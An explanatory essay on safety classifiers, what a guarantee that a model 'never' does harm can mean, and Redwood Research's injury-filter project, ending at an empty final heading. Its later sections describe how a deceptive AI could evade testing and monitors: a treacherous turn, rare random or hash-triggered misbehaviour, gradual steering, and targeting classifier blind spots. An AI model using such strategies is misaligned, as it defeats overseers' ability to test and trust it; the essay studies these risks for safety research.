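# Safety classifiers and the guarantee that a model never produces harmful outputs

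## Classifiers, filters and what "never" can mean

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text, or a command that an AI system is about to run, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models to the public run classifiers alongside the main model because the main model sometimes produces harmful material, such as working malware or instructions for a chemical weapon. Training the main model to decline requests for it helps, but doesn't always work.

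To block outputs with a classifier, the developer also has to choose a threshold, the score at which an output stops being acceptable, and a procedure for outputs that fail. The classifier, threshold and procedure together make a filter. The generator is the model whose outputs the filter checks.

If the classifier were reliable enough, and every output had to pass it before reaching the user, the system as a whole would never produce a harmful output, however badly the generator behaved. Some AI safety researchers have treated this approach as part of a plan for much more powerful systems, where a single failure could be irreversible. Whether the plan can work depends a good deal on what "never" means, and people use the word for at least four different claims.

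### One request, from prompt to reply

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a chatbot safety system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built at the AI company Anthropic. A classifier reads the user's question before the generator starts to reply, then keeps reading as the reply comes out a few tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. It scores the reply together with the question, since a reply that looks innocent alone may be dangerous as the answer to a particular question. Running a good classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so the team put a smaller one in front. The smaller classifier clears roughly nine exchanges in ten and sends the rest to a larger, more accurate one, which makes the final decision. The developers can let the first classifier flag freely because its flags use some extra computing time but don't refuse the user.

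On Anthropic's Fable models, the checks cover files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's own words, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A document the user didn't write can therefore trigger a block.

If every check comes back clean, the user gets the reply. If not, the system may refuse, either before the first word or partway through a sentence. It may instead hand the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with most blocked requests on Fable, notifying the user of the change. Or it may resample, drawing new replies until the classifier accepts one. This works because a generator picks its words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same prompt gives a different reply. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used this method at Redwood Research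 to filter a model that continued stories. Their system drew up to 100 continuations and output nothing if the classifier rejected them all.

Resampling spares the user a refusal, but it raises the risk of a harmful output, because the classifier only has to wrongly accept one draw. Some prompts lead to harm in most of their continuations, and for those the system may need twenty draws. Each draw is another chance for the classifier to accept something it should have rejected, as Daniel Ziegler explained to Filan (2022) in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

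### Moving the threshold

A filter makes two kinds of mistake: misses, which are harmful outputs it accepts, and false alarms, which are harmless outputs it rejects. The invented counts below are for one classifier on 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, so the base rate (the harmful share before filtering) is 1%.

| The filter rejects any score of | Misses, out of 1,000 harmful | False alarms, out of 99,000 harmless |
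|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 or more | 20 | 990 |
| 0.01 or more | 2 | 19,800 |
| 0 or more | 0 | 99,000 |

The classifier and its scores are the same in every row; only the threshold changes. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the miss rate from 10% to 0.2% but raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 20%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold. The filter misclassifies 199 outputs at 0.5 and 19,802 at 0.01, yet anyone who regards a miss as a catastrophe would want the lower threshold. To reduce both error rates at once, a developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless outputs.

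In practice, developers often choose an acceptable rate of false alarms first and then find out what miss rate results. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their main classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots. The final version of their system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's own traffic. Ziegler and colleagues also started from the false alarms, but they could accept far more of them. They looked for the lowest threshold that did not noticeably worsen the stories and ended up near 0.002, where the filter rejected about a quarter of all harmless continuations. This is acceptable in fiction because a story can continue in many ways, and the next sample will probably be good enough. It would not be acceptable to someone who needs a particular bug fixed, because far fewer answers would work.

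Anthropic deliberately made a similar tradeoff when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider than in any earlier launch. After outside researchers reported a way around the safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

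A classifier score of 0.1 need not mean a one-in-ten chance of harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put a demonstration of the story filter online with the threshold at a "10% chance of injury", but warned that the real chance at that score was much lower. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) calls the classifier "extremely uncalibrated". A likelihood score also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader may well find the second more severe. A filter that uses likelihood alone can therefore release an output that is probably safe but would be very harmful if it weren't. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lets developers score by probability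 alone or by probability and severity together, which is the default.

### Sound, permissive and exact filters

The filter in the bottom row of the table has no misses, but it is useless. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines three terms for judging a filter against a rule, which is the set of forbidden outputs. A filter is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output that the generator can produce, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A filter that blocks everything is therefore sound, and one that blocks nothing is permissive.

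A filter can be made sound by sacrificing the generator's usefulness, so a safety claim means little without a measure of how much usefulness is lost. Ziegler told Filan that without measuring the quality of the filtered stories, a classifier that calls everything unsafe would get a perfect score. The Redwood team asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered continuations, and wanted them to prefer the filtered one about half the time. Shlegeris wanted a "conservative" classifier, one that never accepts a dangerous output but may reject safe ones as long as quality does not drop much. In the terms above, that is a sound filter that is permissive enough for the task. Exactness is a stronger requirement, and Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules no computable filter can meet it if the generator can produce every possible string.

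A filter is sound if it catches every harmful output the generator could produce. Even one miss in a sample shows that a filter is not sound, but finding no misses doesn't prove that it is. This is much of why it is hard to guarantee that a model "never" produces harmful outputs.

### Four things "never" can mean

A developer who announces that a system never produces harmful outputs might be making any of these claims, from the weakest to the strongest:

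1. Nobody saw a failure in testing.
2. The failure rate is below a stated number on a stated distribution of inputs.
3. No failure occurs on any input in a stated set.
4. No failure occurs on any input at all.

The evidence for the weakest claim is a record of the tests, and its strength depends on how much effort went into them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype filter and that none found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Somebody found one in the week-long public demonstration that followed, which used eight questions. The first report was true but narrower than "never", since a tester who got answers to only some of the questions would not have counted against it.

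A failure rate is the share of the whole system's outputs, after filtering, that are harmful. In the table above, the filter with its threshold at 0.1 releases 98,030 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, or about one in 4,900. To support a claim about the failure rate, a developer needs trustworthy labels and a large random sample from the stated distribution (last month's traffic, say). To say with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in a million is harmful, the developer must check about three million and find no harmful ones. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 story continuations, and their best and worst classifiers still differed by only one miss, two against three. A measured rate applies only to the distribution sampled, so if people start using the system for something else, someone has to measure it again.

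Sampling cannot establish a claim about every input in a set unless the set is small enough to test in full. Otherwise the claim needs a proof, and a claim proved this way is called a certificate. In the standard academic example, from image recognition, the set contains every picture that differs from a given one by a change too small to see. A certificate for that set does not cover a picture of something else. The ranking from weakest to strongest is therefore a little too simple. A proof over a tiny set may be less useful to a user than a good measurement on ordinary traffic, because most of what the user types will fall outside the set.

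A proof of the strongest claim must cover every possible prompt and every random choice the generator might make in answering it, since a prompt that gives a harmless reply 999 times may give a harmful one on the next draw. Testing can refute the claim by finding a single counterexample, but no amount of testing can establish it. A proof is easy when the rule is a finite list of banned phrases, because a short program can check any string for them. Such a list can't define harm, and Anthropic concedes that making any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

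People switch between these meanings, sometimes knowingly. Redwood's stated aim was a model that never continues a story with an injury, which is the strongest claim. Shlegeris wrote in the same post that he was not sure how seriously to take the "never", and that one could think of the goal as some number of "nines of reliability" (99.9% is three nines), which is a failure rate. Where a rule defines forbidden outputs by their meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend openly restating "never" as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also ask anyone who offers an assurance to say which parts are proved, which are measured and which are only expected.

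That advice is sensible for most harms but less suited to the one that first interested Redwood. Ziegler told Filan that recoverable failures might be acceptable at some low rate, but that AI systems taking irrecoverable control from humanity should not happen "ever". Any tolerated rate for that event would have to be too low to measure by waiting for failures.

### What counts as harmful

All four claims use the word "harmful", and none of them can be true or false until someone defines it. The Redwood project shows how much work a definition takes even when the rule looks trivial. The team chose injuries to characters in fan fiction because they expected ordinary people to recognise an injury. Their written definition asks whether, on the most natural reading, the new sentence introduces an injury to a living person or animal, or reveals an earlier injury to be worse than it seemed. Illness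 and death count as injuries, and any injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

The labelling rules were hard to apply to some stories. Officially, damage to skeletons and robots did not count. It was unclear how to treat vampires, who are undead but otherwise rather like people, or the Terminator, who is a cyborg. Shlegeris mentions a body of fan fiction full of fights between characters who seem at first to have no minds and turn out later to have them, so the right label depends on what the story reveals later. Surge AI, a firm that supplied labellers, gives hard shoves, slaps on the arm and zombies as other difficult cases.

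Those cases differ from one in which the rule was clear and a classifier misapplied it. In the prompt, a narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger. One of the project's classifiers accepted the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." Any reader who knew the definition would have rejected it, because the man has been shot. More data or a larger model might fix that error, but neither would settle the vampire case, because the classifier has no right answer to learn until somebody extends the rule.

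A rough way to tell the two apart is to check whether careful readers who know the rule agree. Ziegler and colleagues report that pairs of Redwood's labellers disagreed 0.39% of the time on ordinary story continuations and 10.2% of the time on examples that people had written specifically to fool the classifiers. People who search hard for failures evidently end up near the edge of the rule, where it is least clear, so some of what they find reflects the rule's ambiguity. The ordinary test data also contained ambiguous cases. Across four versions of the classifier, the filter missed four different continuations, and the researchers judged only one of them to be clearly injurious. In another, one character tells a second that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt or that he was drunk.

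One case fit neither description. In one story, two priests aim deadly spells at a character named Fil, and the continuation says that a few "were successful". The simplest reading is that Fil is hurt. The classifier did not flag an injury, and when Shlegeris gave the passage to smaller language models to continue, they wrote as if nothing had happened to Fil. He did not count this as a failure because the project was a rehearsal for AI systems that do harm knowingly, though he said he wasn't certain this was right. The same exception would be hard to justify for a medical advice filter, since a patient is no better off when the model doesn't understand its own mistake.

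Ziegler later said in the interview with Filan that the definition of injury had been too broad, so the classifier was tested on many borderline cases. He would now define the true catastrophe narrowly and use a broader definition for training. Errors on cases that met only the broader definition would then matter little, and "never" would apply only to the narrow one. Anthropic's safety margin has the same structure.

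The method assumes that the core has a clear boundary, which it lacks in some fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Over the following weeks, its staff rewrote the document that defines the classifier's scope, with comments from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples made from it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests then fell back to a weaker model. When the launch version blocked a question about a lab result, it was applying the broad rule correctly, but the same block would be a false alarm under the new rule.

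## The argument from reliable detection to a model that never does harm

Redwood began the injury project in August 2021 at the suggestion of Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend). The team wanted to practise on a small problem that resembled a much larger one, and didn't especially care about violence in fan fiction itself. Suppose some future system must never show a certain behaviour, such as killing everyone or deceiving its creators, and its developers can check, but only slowly, whether an output shows that behaviour. The question in *Redwood Research's current project* is how the developers could use that slow check to build a system that never misbehaves in this way.

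### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano splits alignment roughly into two problems. In *Low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of the AI's decisions matters very little. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Drafting routine emails is probably low-stakes. If the inputs change and the system starts doing badly, the developers retrain it on the new inputs before it does much harm.

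Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k the number of decisions that pass before the developers can retrain on the latest data. The goal is for the total loss, compared with that of a perfectly aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T. If T rises from ten thousand to a million, √T rises only from 100 to 1,000, so a hundred times as many decisions raise the bound only tenfold. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for a simple class of learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but can't prove it. However, if one decision can end in disaster, ρ is about as large as everything at stake, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

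Low-stakes problems can still be hard, because the developers need to know which decisions were good. Filan imagines Amazon hiring a robot as chief executive. The company couldn't make the robot's decisions itself or be sure how to grade them. Christiano thinks a world of low-stakes decisions could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

In a high-stakes setting, one decision can do damage that no retraining will undo. Judging a decision may be quite easy there. The difficulty is that the system has to get every decision right, including decisions on inputs that nobody thought of during training. Christiano, in *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, describes the danger he has in mind as a "treacherous turn": an AI looks nice while people are in control and turns on them once they can no longer correct it. (He also discloses that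 he proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, so he may be biased in its favour.)

The injury project models this high-stakes problem. Most readers can recognise an injury, but they are too slow and expensive to read every continuation while the system is in use. Redwood could have chosen a rule that a program checks instantly, but Ziegler told Filan that researchers might then be tempted to "cheat" by calling the program far more often than they could consult a real judge.

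### The 2016 version

Christiano had worked on the high-stakes problem for years by then. *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), which he first published in 2016, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. One example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. An "oracle", perhaps a quality analyst, can look at a record of what the AI saw and did and say whether it was catastrophic. The developers can consult the oracle as often as they like during training, even about invented situations, but there is no time to consult it when the car is on the road.

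With unlimited computing power, the developers could run the AI in every possible environment before each drive. Whenever the oracle reported a catastrophe, they would add that record to the training data with a penalty and start again. Christiano shows that a competent learner would eventually stop failing. But there are far too many possible environments to test, so he replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second AI rewarded for constructing situations in which the main one fails. If the adversary fails some fixed number of times in a row, the developers go ahead with the drive and hope that no real situation will cause a catastrophe either. Christiano wrote that this approach had "serious problems" and wouldn't work on its own.

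This version has no separate classifier, because the AI itself has to learn to avoid whatever the oracle would condemn. In 2019, a commenter called avturchin suggested adding a second network, trained to predict the oracle's verdicts, that the AI could consult when there is no time to ask the oracle. Redwood's plan has the same structure.

### The premises

The 2021 argument can be set out like this:

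1. A slow, trusted judge can recognise the harm.
2. A cheap classifier can copy that judge conservatively, with almost no misses on any input.
3. Enough harmless outputs remain for the filtered system to stay useful.
4. The filter can check every output, or developers can build its standard into the generator.

Therefore the system almost never does harm.

The conclusion follows because the only harmful outputs released are those the classifier misses. The argument is attractive because developers don't have to understand or trust the generator as long as they can trust the classifier.

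### Can the judge recognise the harm?

Shlegeris says the judge could be a person who considers whether an output is obviously terrible, or an "amplified" deliberation, which is roughly a person with a great deal of AI help. Either can work slowly, because the judging happens during training, on simulated situations in which a terrible decision hurts nobody.

Even with more time, a human judge may not recognize every catastrophe, because a powerful AI might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, as Christiano wrote in *Learning with catastrophes*. He proposed using a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training as the judge, but nobody knows how to build such a team for a very capable system. The same problem of judging arises in the low-stakes setting, on which Christiano was spending most of his time in 2021. Splitting alignment in two lets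 researchers work on each half separately, but applying the argument to a powerful AI requires both.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments on the same post that if the judge looks only at outcomes, no AI could pass in an environment where a catastrophe happens whatever it does, as when a bridge collapses under a self-driving car that was driving perfectly. The judge has to ask whether the AI made a decision that it could have known was terrible. Christiano's definition includes a similar condition, since it counts a record as catastrophic only if the agent decided very badly in a situation that it could fairly be expected to handle. Shah replied that the method then avoids only the catastrophes that someone could have foreseen, and that the post should have said so. He seems right. Even if every premise is true, "never does harm" has to mean "never does anything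 that a good judge, knowing what the system knew, would have condemned".

### Can a classifier copy the judge with almost no misses?

The argument is plausible largely because the classifier acts "conservatively", so it needs to be right only about what it accepts. Christiano also points out that the task is extremely easy compared with what language models have already learned. A model that can write a fight scene has learned what a stabbing is, so it should need to learn little more to recognise one reliably. However, ordinary training doesn't make models reliable on rare and strange inputs.

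*Redwood Research's current project* points out that any method for finding outputs the classifier is likely to misjudge can also run alongside the classifier in use, a point that Shlegeris says repeatedly tripped him up. If a second model detects injuries that the first one misses, the filter can use both. If the classifier has rejected 99 continuations of a prompt, its acceptance of the hundredth is suspect, so the filter can become stricter with each rejection. Developers can therefore use some additional computing power to reject more outputs wherever they can predict the classifier's mistakes. The remaining misses are those that no available method predicts, and the second premise is true only if there are almost none.

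There are reasons to doubt the second premise, which is about worst-case performance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that every current machine-learning system is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail. Even game-playing systems similar to AlphaZero, which are far better than any human at their game, turned out to be highly vulnerable. This is evidence against an assumption safety researchers had often made, that the weakness would disappear as systems became more capable. Worst-case performance may therefore continue to lag behind average performance.

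A conservative (low) threshold catches outputs that the classifier scores as possibly harmful, but it misses harmful outputs that the classifier confidently scores as safe, and an attacker will look for exactly those. To catch them, the classifier would have to detect that it doesn't understand something and reject the output for that reason. Shlegeris thought a version of the project that reliably elicited this kind of ignorance might be worth doing, but Redwood was working on a different version.

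Redwood's main reply was adversarial training, in which people search for failures, train the classifier on what they find, and search again. Christiano had described the limits of this approach in 2018. Suppose it takes 2ᴺ seconds of searching to find the Nth failure. A year of searching then finds 24 failures, and ten years find only 28. In deployment, the model will receive far more inputs than any test team can try, so some will cause failures that the testers didn't find. Christiano's suggestions for narrowing the gap included letting testers look inside the model, or even change some of its internal calculations, so that they can find a weakness without constructing the input that triggers it. These are proposals for research and don't show that the premise is true. The second premise has the weakest support of the four, and it is the one Redwood chose to test.

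### Does enough remain?

Christiano thought that Redwood could accept a fairly high false alarm rate because most inputs in practice are "obviously safe". Little is lost if the model has to be cautious about the riskiest few. False alarms may become much more common on unfamiliar inputs, but then the system just behaves cautiously until its developers retrain it.

A false alarm is a low-stakes mistake because its effect is small and averages out over many decisions, and retraining can correct it, but a miss may be irreversible. Suppose a miss is a billion times as bad as a false alarm, which only means drawing another sample. A filter that minimises expected loss should then reject any output whose chance of being harmful is above about one in a billion, even though nearly all the outputs close to that threshold are harmless. No existing classifier gives meaningful scores at probabilities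 that low, but the calculation shows why the two error rates should be treated so differently.

How useful the model appears after filtering depends heavily on which passages it is tested on. Shlegeris reports that fewer than 1% of randomly chosen fan fiction excerpts are at all likely to continue with an injury, so a test on random excerpts mostly covers cases where the filtered model can easily do well. If Redwood measured quality only on passages that led to an injury in the original story, the filtered model would have to find a good alternative to the obvious next sentence every time. Shlegeris did not think either choice was clearly correct.

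The choice matters more outside fiction. A company might want a powerful AI for work that resembles the forbidden behaviour, such as vaccine research or testing a network's defences. A conservative filter would reject much of the work the customer is paying for. Ziegler calls this loss the "alignment tax", and told Filan that it is also a safety problem because developers have a strong incentive to cut corners if a safe system is much less capable than an unsafe one. A filter can't prevent harm if developers leave it off. The premise is weakest where useful and harmful outputs are nearly the same.

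### Can the filter cover everything?

A filter can check every output if the developers are willing to pay for it. With resampling, each reply may require several runs of both models, and Shlegeris worried that this would be too expensive to compete. Redwood therefore also planned to train a single generator to meet the classifier's standard by itself, using the classifier's scores as the reward.

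The injury classifier reads one new sentence at a time, so it can miss harms that build up over many steps, none of which looks harmful. This may be a deeper problem than cost. Filan raised a version of it with Ziegler, in which a deceptive AI could gradually steer events towards a situation unlike anything in its training and misbehave only there. Ziegler agreed that this was very plausible. He answered that the steering is itself unacceptable, so the failure occurs when the AI starts to steer, and the judge has to catch it then.

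That answer saves the fourth premise by making the first more demanding. The judge has to recognise preparation for harm in actions that may each have an innocent explanation, and identifying stab wounds in stories gives it no practice at doing so.

### Ten to thirty nines

Most machine-learning researchers would be pleased with a classifier that catches 99.99% (four nines) of harmful outputs. Christiano wanted Redwood to think in terms of 10 to 30 nines. At ten nines, the classifier misses one in ten billion harmful outputs.

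The target is this extreme for two reasons. First, a system may produce many times more outputs after release than in training, and even one failure could be too many. Second, the inputs may change "in an unlucky way", and the extra nines are a safety margin against changes that nobody can predict. If people began to use the system for something new and misses became a million times more common as a result, a classifier with four nines would be useless, but one with fifteen would still have nine.

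Nobody could confirm ten nines by sampling, since that would take about thirty billion correctly labelled harmful outputs without a single miss. Labelling errors would make the measurement meaningless long before then. Redwood's labellers disagreed so often on ordinary continuations that, under the full definition of injury, their labels are too inconsistent to verify even three nines. A target of ten nines makes sense only for harms so blatant that careful people never disagree about them. In practice the project aimed lower. Filan suggested that the team was going for the third, fourth or fifth nine, and Ziegler replied that they wanted many more nines than they had achieved.

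The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has since worked on the measurement problem. Its researchers want to analyse the algorithms inside a model to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, instead of waiting for failures to appear in samples. They would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small. The estimate would have to stay accurate as training lowered it. The method could in principle estimate the frequency of events too rare to observe, but several parts of it are still research goals.

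### Learning the rule and verifying the model

Two separate things can go wrong when developers replace the filter with a trained generator. The classifier may have learned the wrong rule, so that it accepts some injuries. Or the generator may break the rule that the classifier did learn, by writing sentences that the classifier would reject. Christiano describes the corresponding tasks as learning a specification with few misses, and verifying that the model meets the learned specification. (A specification, in his sense, is a precise statement of what counts as forbidden.)

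If a classifier wrongly accepts every death by poison, a generator that writes only stories the classifier accepts meets the learned specification perfectly but may still write stories in which characters are fatally poisoned. Even a flawless classifier would not prevent harmful output from a generator that was trained on its verdicts but runs without a filter and writes one story in a million that the classifier would reject.

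Learning the specification is hard because nobody can write the rule down exactly, so a person has to judge every example. Verifying the generator is easier in one respect, because the classifier is a computer program and the team can use it to check millions of outputs for less than people would charge to read a few thousand. But those millions are still a sample, and ten nines would need something closer to a proof covering all inputs, which is extremely difficult for a large neural network. Christiano wrote that he was "genuinely unsure" which task was harder.

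A filter that stays in place avoids the verification problem almost entirely. A few lines of ordinary code can block every output the classifier rejects, whatever the generator writes, so individual outputs pose a risk only when the classifier misses a harmful one. For safety alone, then, keeping the filter is the better choice, and the case for a trained generator rests mostly on cost.

### Honest mistakes and chosen moments

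When Redwood's generator injures a character, it is continuing the story in a likely way, not trying to evade detection. Christiano calls such injuries "honest mistakes" and considers them the one deep difference between the project and the danger he worries about, an AI that behaves well until it has a chance to do something terrible. He guessed that this difference made the project about half as valuable as it would otherwise have been.

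Ziegler described to Filan two ways in which a deceptive AI might decide when to misbehave. It could wait for a sign that training is over, such as an event in the news that its developers couldn't have faked. Or, if it can't tell training from use, it could misbehave at random but very rarely. If it did so once in a billion outputs, testers who examined ten million would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen. Over a hundred billion outputs in use, it would happen about a hundred times.

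Such an AI doesn't need a source of randomness. In an example from the Redwood paper, the model computes a hash of its input (a scrambled number that changes completely if the input changes at all) and misbehaves only if the hash begins with 80 zeros in binary. That trigger is too rare to expect in real use, since at a trillion inputs a day it would take billions of years to come up by chance. With 40 zeros, it would come up about once a day, and testers who tried ten million random inputs would almost certainly miss it.

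A filter offers some protection against all this because it classifies the generator's outputs regardless of why the generator produced them. If an AI waits three years and then writes something harmful, the classifier processes that output like any other. But a generator trying to do harm has a reason to find the classifier's blind spots and target them. Redwood's generator produced a miss only when its ordinary writing happened to fall in a blind spot, so a miss rate measured on its outputs may greatly understate the rate for a generator that seeks out those blind spots.

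The protection is weaker still if developers remove the filter and rely on training. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reports in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training* that adversarial training taught a model with deliberately hidden bad behaviour to recognise the test inputs and behave well on them.

Christiano has argued that deliberate harm might in one respect be easier to prevent than honest error. An AI can make mistakes in endless ways, and in 2018 he doubted that anyone could eliminate them all. But to pursue a harmful goal competently, an AI has to use abilities it acquired in training, and it must have used those abilities on ordinary training examples. Researchers could therefore look for them in the model's internal workings, if they had tools to read those workings. Christiano described his hopes for this approach as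 speculative.

Some later researchers have made this distinction part of what the classifier detects. *Misalignment classifiers* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute's control team and others on classifiers that read the record of an AI agent's actions. They flag an attempted action only if the agent knew it was breaking its developer's rules. Such a classifier would ignore an accidental injury in a story, however gruesome, and would have to infer what the agent knew from its words and actions.

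## The injury filter, a first test of the argument

Redwood spent about a year testing whether a cheap classifier can copy a trusted judge with almost no misses. The researchers hoped to build an injury filter so reliable that nobody could find a failure even by trying. The filter they built rarely failed on ordinary stories, but a contractor could still find a failure in under half an hour on average.

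### Building the filter

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing an injury. Its generator was GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Redwood trained it further on part of a fan fiction archive, taking the files that came first when sorted by name. Many of these were about Alex Rider, the teenage spy in a series of novels, and the generator kept adding him to unrelated stories. The classifier was a much smaller language model, a version of DeBERTa with 304 million parameters.

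Ziegler and colleagues started with 166,210 labelled passages, each made up of a prompt and a continuation. Injuries are rare in randomly chosen passages, so the team used simple rules to find likely ones. For example, the word "sliced" suggested an injury if the passage mentioned a sword nearby and no bread. About 10% of the passages contained an injury. Labellers could answer "Unsure", and the team counted those passages as injuries in training to make the classifier more cautious.

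The researchers set the threshold at about 0.2%, the lowest value at which they were confident that raters would prefer the filtered text at least 48% of the time (50% would mean no loss of quality). The filter rejected more than half of the generator's continuations, yet in a final check on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the unfiltered text only about 51% of the time. For 3 to 13 of those prompts, depending on the version of the classifier, the filter rejected all 100 attempts and the system produced nothing.

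This result is impressive, but open-ended fiction made it easier to achieve. Ziegler accepted in his interview with Filan that a generator that kept writing about Alex Rider may have set a low standard for the filtered text to match. The raters also judged only one sentence at a time. The blogger Scott Alexander tried the system for *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* and shows a batch of continuations for a scene with a nuclear bomb. The only one that passed the filter was the start of an author's note, which described no injury but did not continue the story.

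### Three rounds of adversarial training

Redwood ran three rounds of adversarial training. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would miss. In the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones. In the third, contractors edited existing violent passages using software that suggested wording changes. People labelled all the results, because many attempts no longer described an injury.

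After each round the team trained a new classifier. They removed one ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added, so that no classifier benefited from more data. They then tested all four versions on 100,033 new passages not selected for violence. These contained 2,447 injuries, a base rate of 2.4%.

| Training data | Adversarial passages added | Misses, out of 2,447 injuries | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) |
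|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages only | 0 | 2 | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) |
| With handwritten examples | 1,492 | 3 | 0.0049% (0 to 0.0100%) |
| With paraphrases as well | 12,514 | 2 | 0.0034% (0 to 0.0080%) |
| With edited passages as well | 4,904 | 2 | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |

The researchers accounted for the extra risk from resampling in their estimates of the failure rates by weighting each prompt by one divided by its acceptance rate, which they measured on 100 fresh continuations. A prompt for which the classifier accepts only one continuation in twenty counts twenty times as much as one whose continuations all pass.

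Even the classifier trained without adversarial examples cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%, or from about one output in 41 to one in 33,000. The final version's estimate is slightly lower, at 0.002%, but the difference isn't meaningful, because these estimates all rest on two or three misses and their intervals overlap almost entirely. Ziegler and colleagues say the true uncertainty is probably even larger, since their sample could easily have left out a rare miss on a heavily weighted prompt.

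Adversarial training made the filter harder to attack. With the editing software, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a miss in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the software, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier also rejected most of the passages that had got past earlier versions, whereas the passages that got past the final one worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. Training apparently fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones.

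### Why the two gains were so different

The filter made injuries roughly a thousand times rarer in ordinary use than they were without a filter. Ordinary training and a strict threshold account for nearly all of that gain. Adversarial training only doubled an attacker's work compared with a filter trained without it, and it had no measurable effect on ordinary stories.

But even the filter as a whole protected much better against accidental failures than against deliberate attacks. In ordinary stories, most injuries are described plainly enough for the classifier to recognise them, and the strict threshold catches many of the doubtful ones. An attacker can search for injuries the classifier misses, and Redwood's contractors could tell whether they were getting closer by watching the score change as they edited. Someone reading random outputs of the original filtered system at ten seconds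 each would need about 92 hours, on average, to find an injury, while the contractors needed 13 minutes.

The contractors also had more freedom than an ordinary user would. They could write the continuation as well as the prompt, including sentences that the generator would almost never produce. The team considered excluding such sentences but allowed them, partly to get more data and partly because a generator that was trying to do harm could also choose unlikely sentences, as Ziegler explained to Filan. The 13 minutes are therefore a fair measure of the filter's resistance to a hostile generator, but an ordinary user would probably have found it harder to get an injury out of the generator the team used.

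Doubling an attacker's time might still add up to a long delay if developers could do it repeatedly. But ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, would raise the time from 13 minutes to only 222 hours, less than six weeks of full-time work for one person. There is also no reason to think that the tenth doubling would be as easy as the first.

The results also show that developers can learn little from an ordinary test about how well a classifier resists attacks. Even with 100,033 labelled passages, Redwood could not distinguish a classifier that took 13 minutes to beat from one that took 26.

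### The retraction

Redwood's first blog post about these results presented them as a success. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the first post's tone had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen "well short". They added a notice to the original post.

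After the paper was published, its co-author Nate Thomas used the editing software to look for blatant failures. In one, which took him about 40 minutes to find, a man kneels beside the woman he loves and they talk about walking in the garden. The next sentence begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and ends with a jumble of words about patrol vehicles and night-time spying. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, low enough to pass.

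The example undermines one of the paper's more hopeful findings, that the failures left after adversarial training were milder. A researcher had rated ten of the contractors' passages for each classifier, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled, and those that fooled the later classifiers seemed less severe. The worst of the ten for the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. But Ziegler and colleagues had already noted in the paper that they could find failures involving direct injuries themselves, partly because they searched differently from the contractors. The ratings evidently reflected what the contractors tended to write, and the classifier would accept much worse passages.

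### What went wrong

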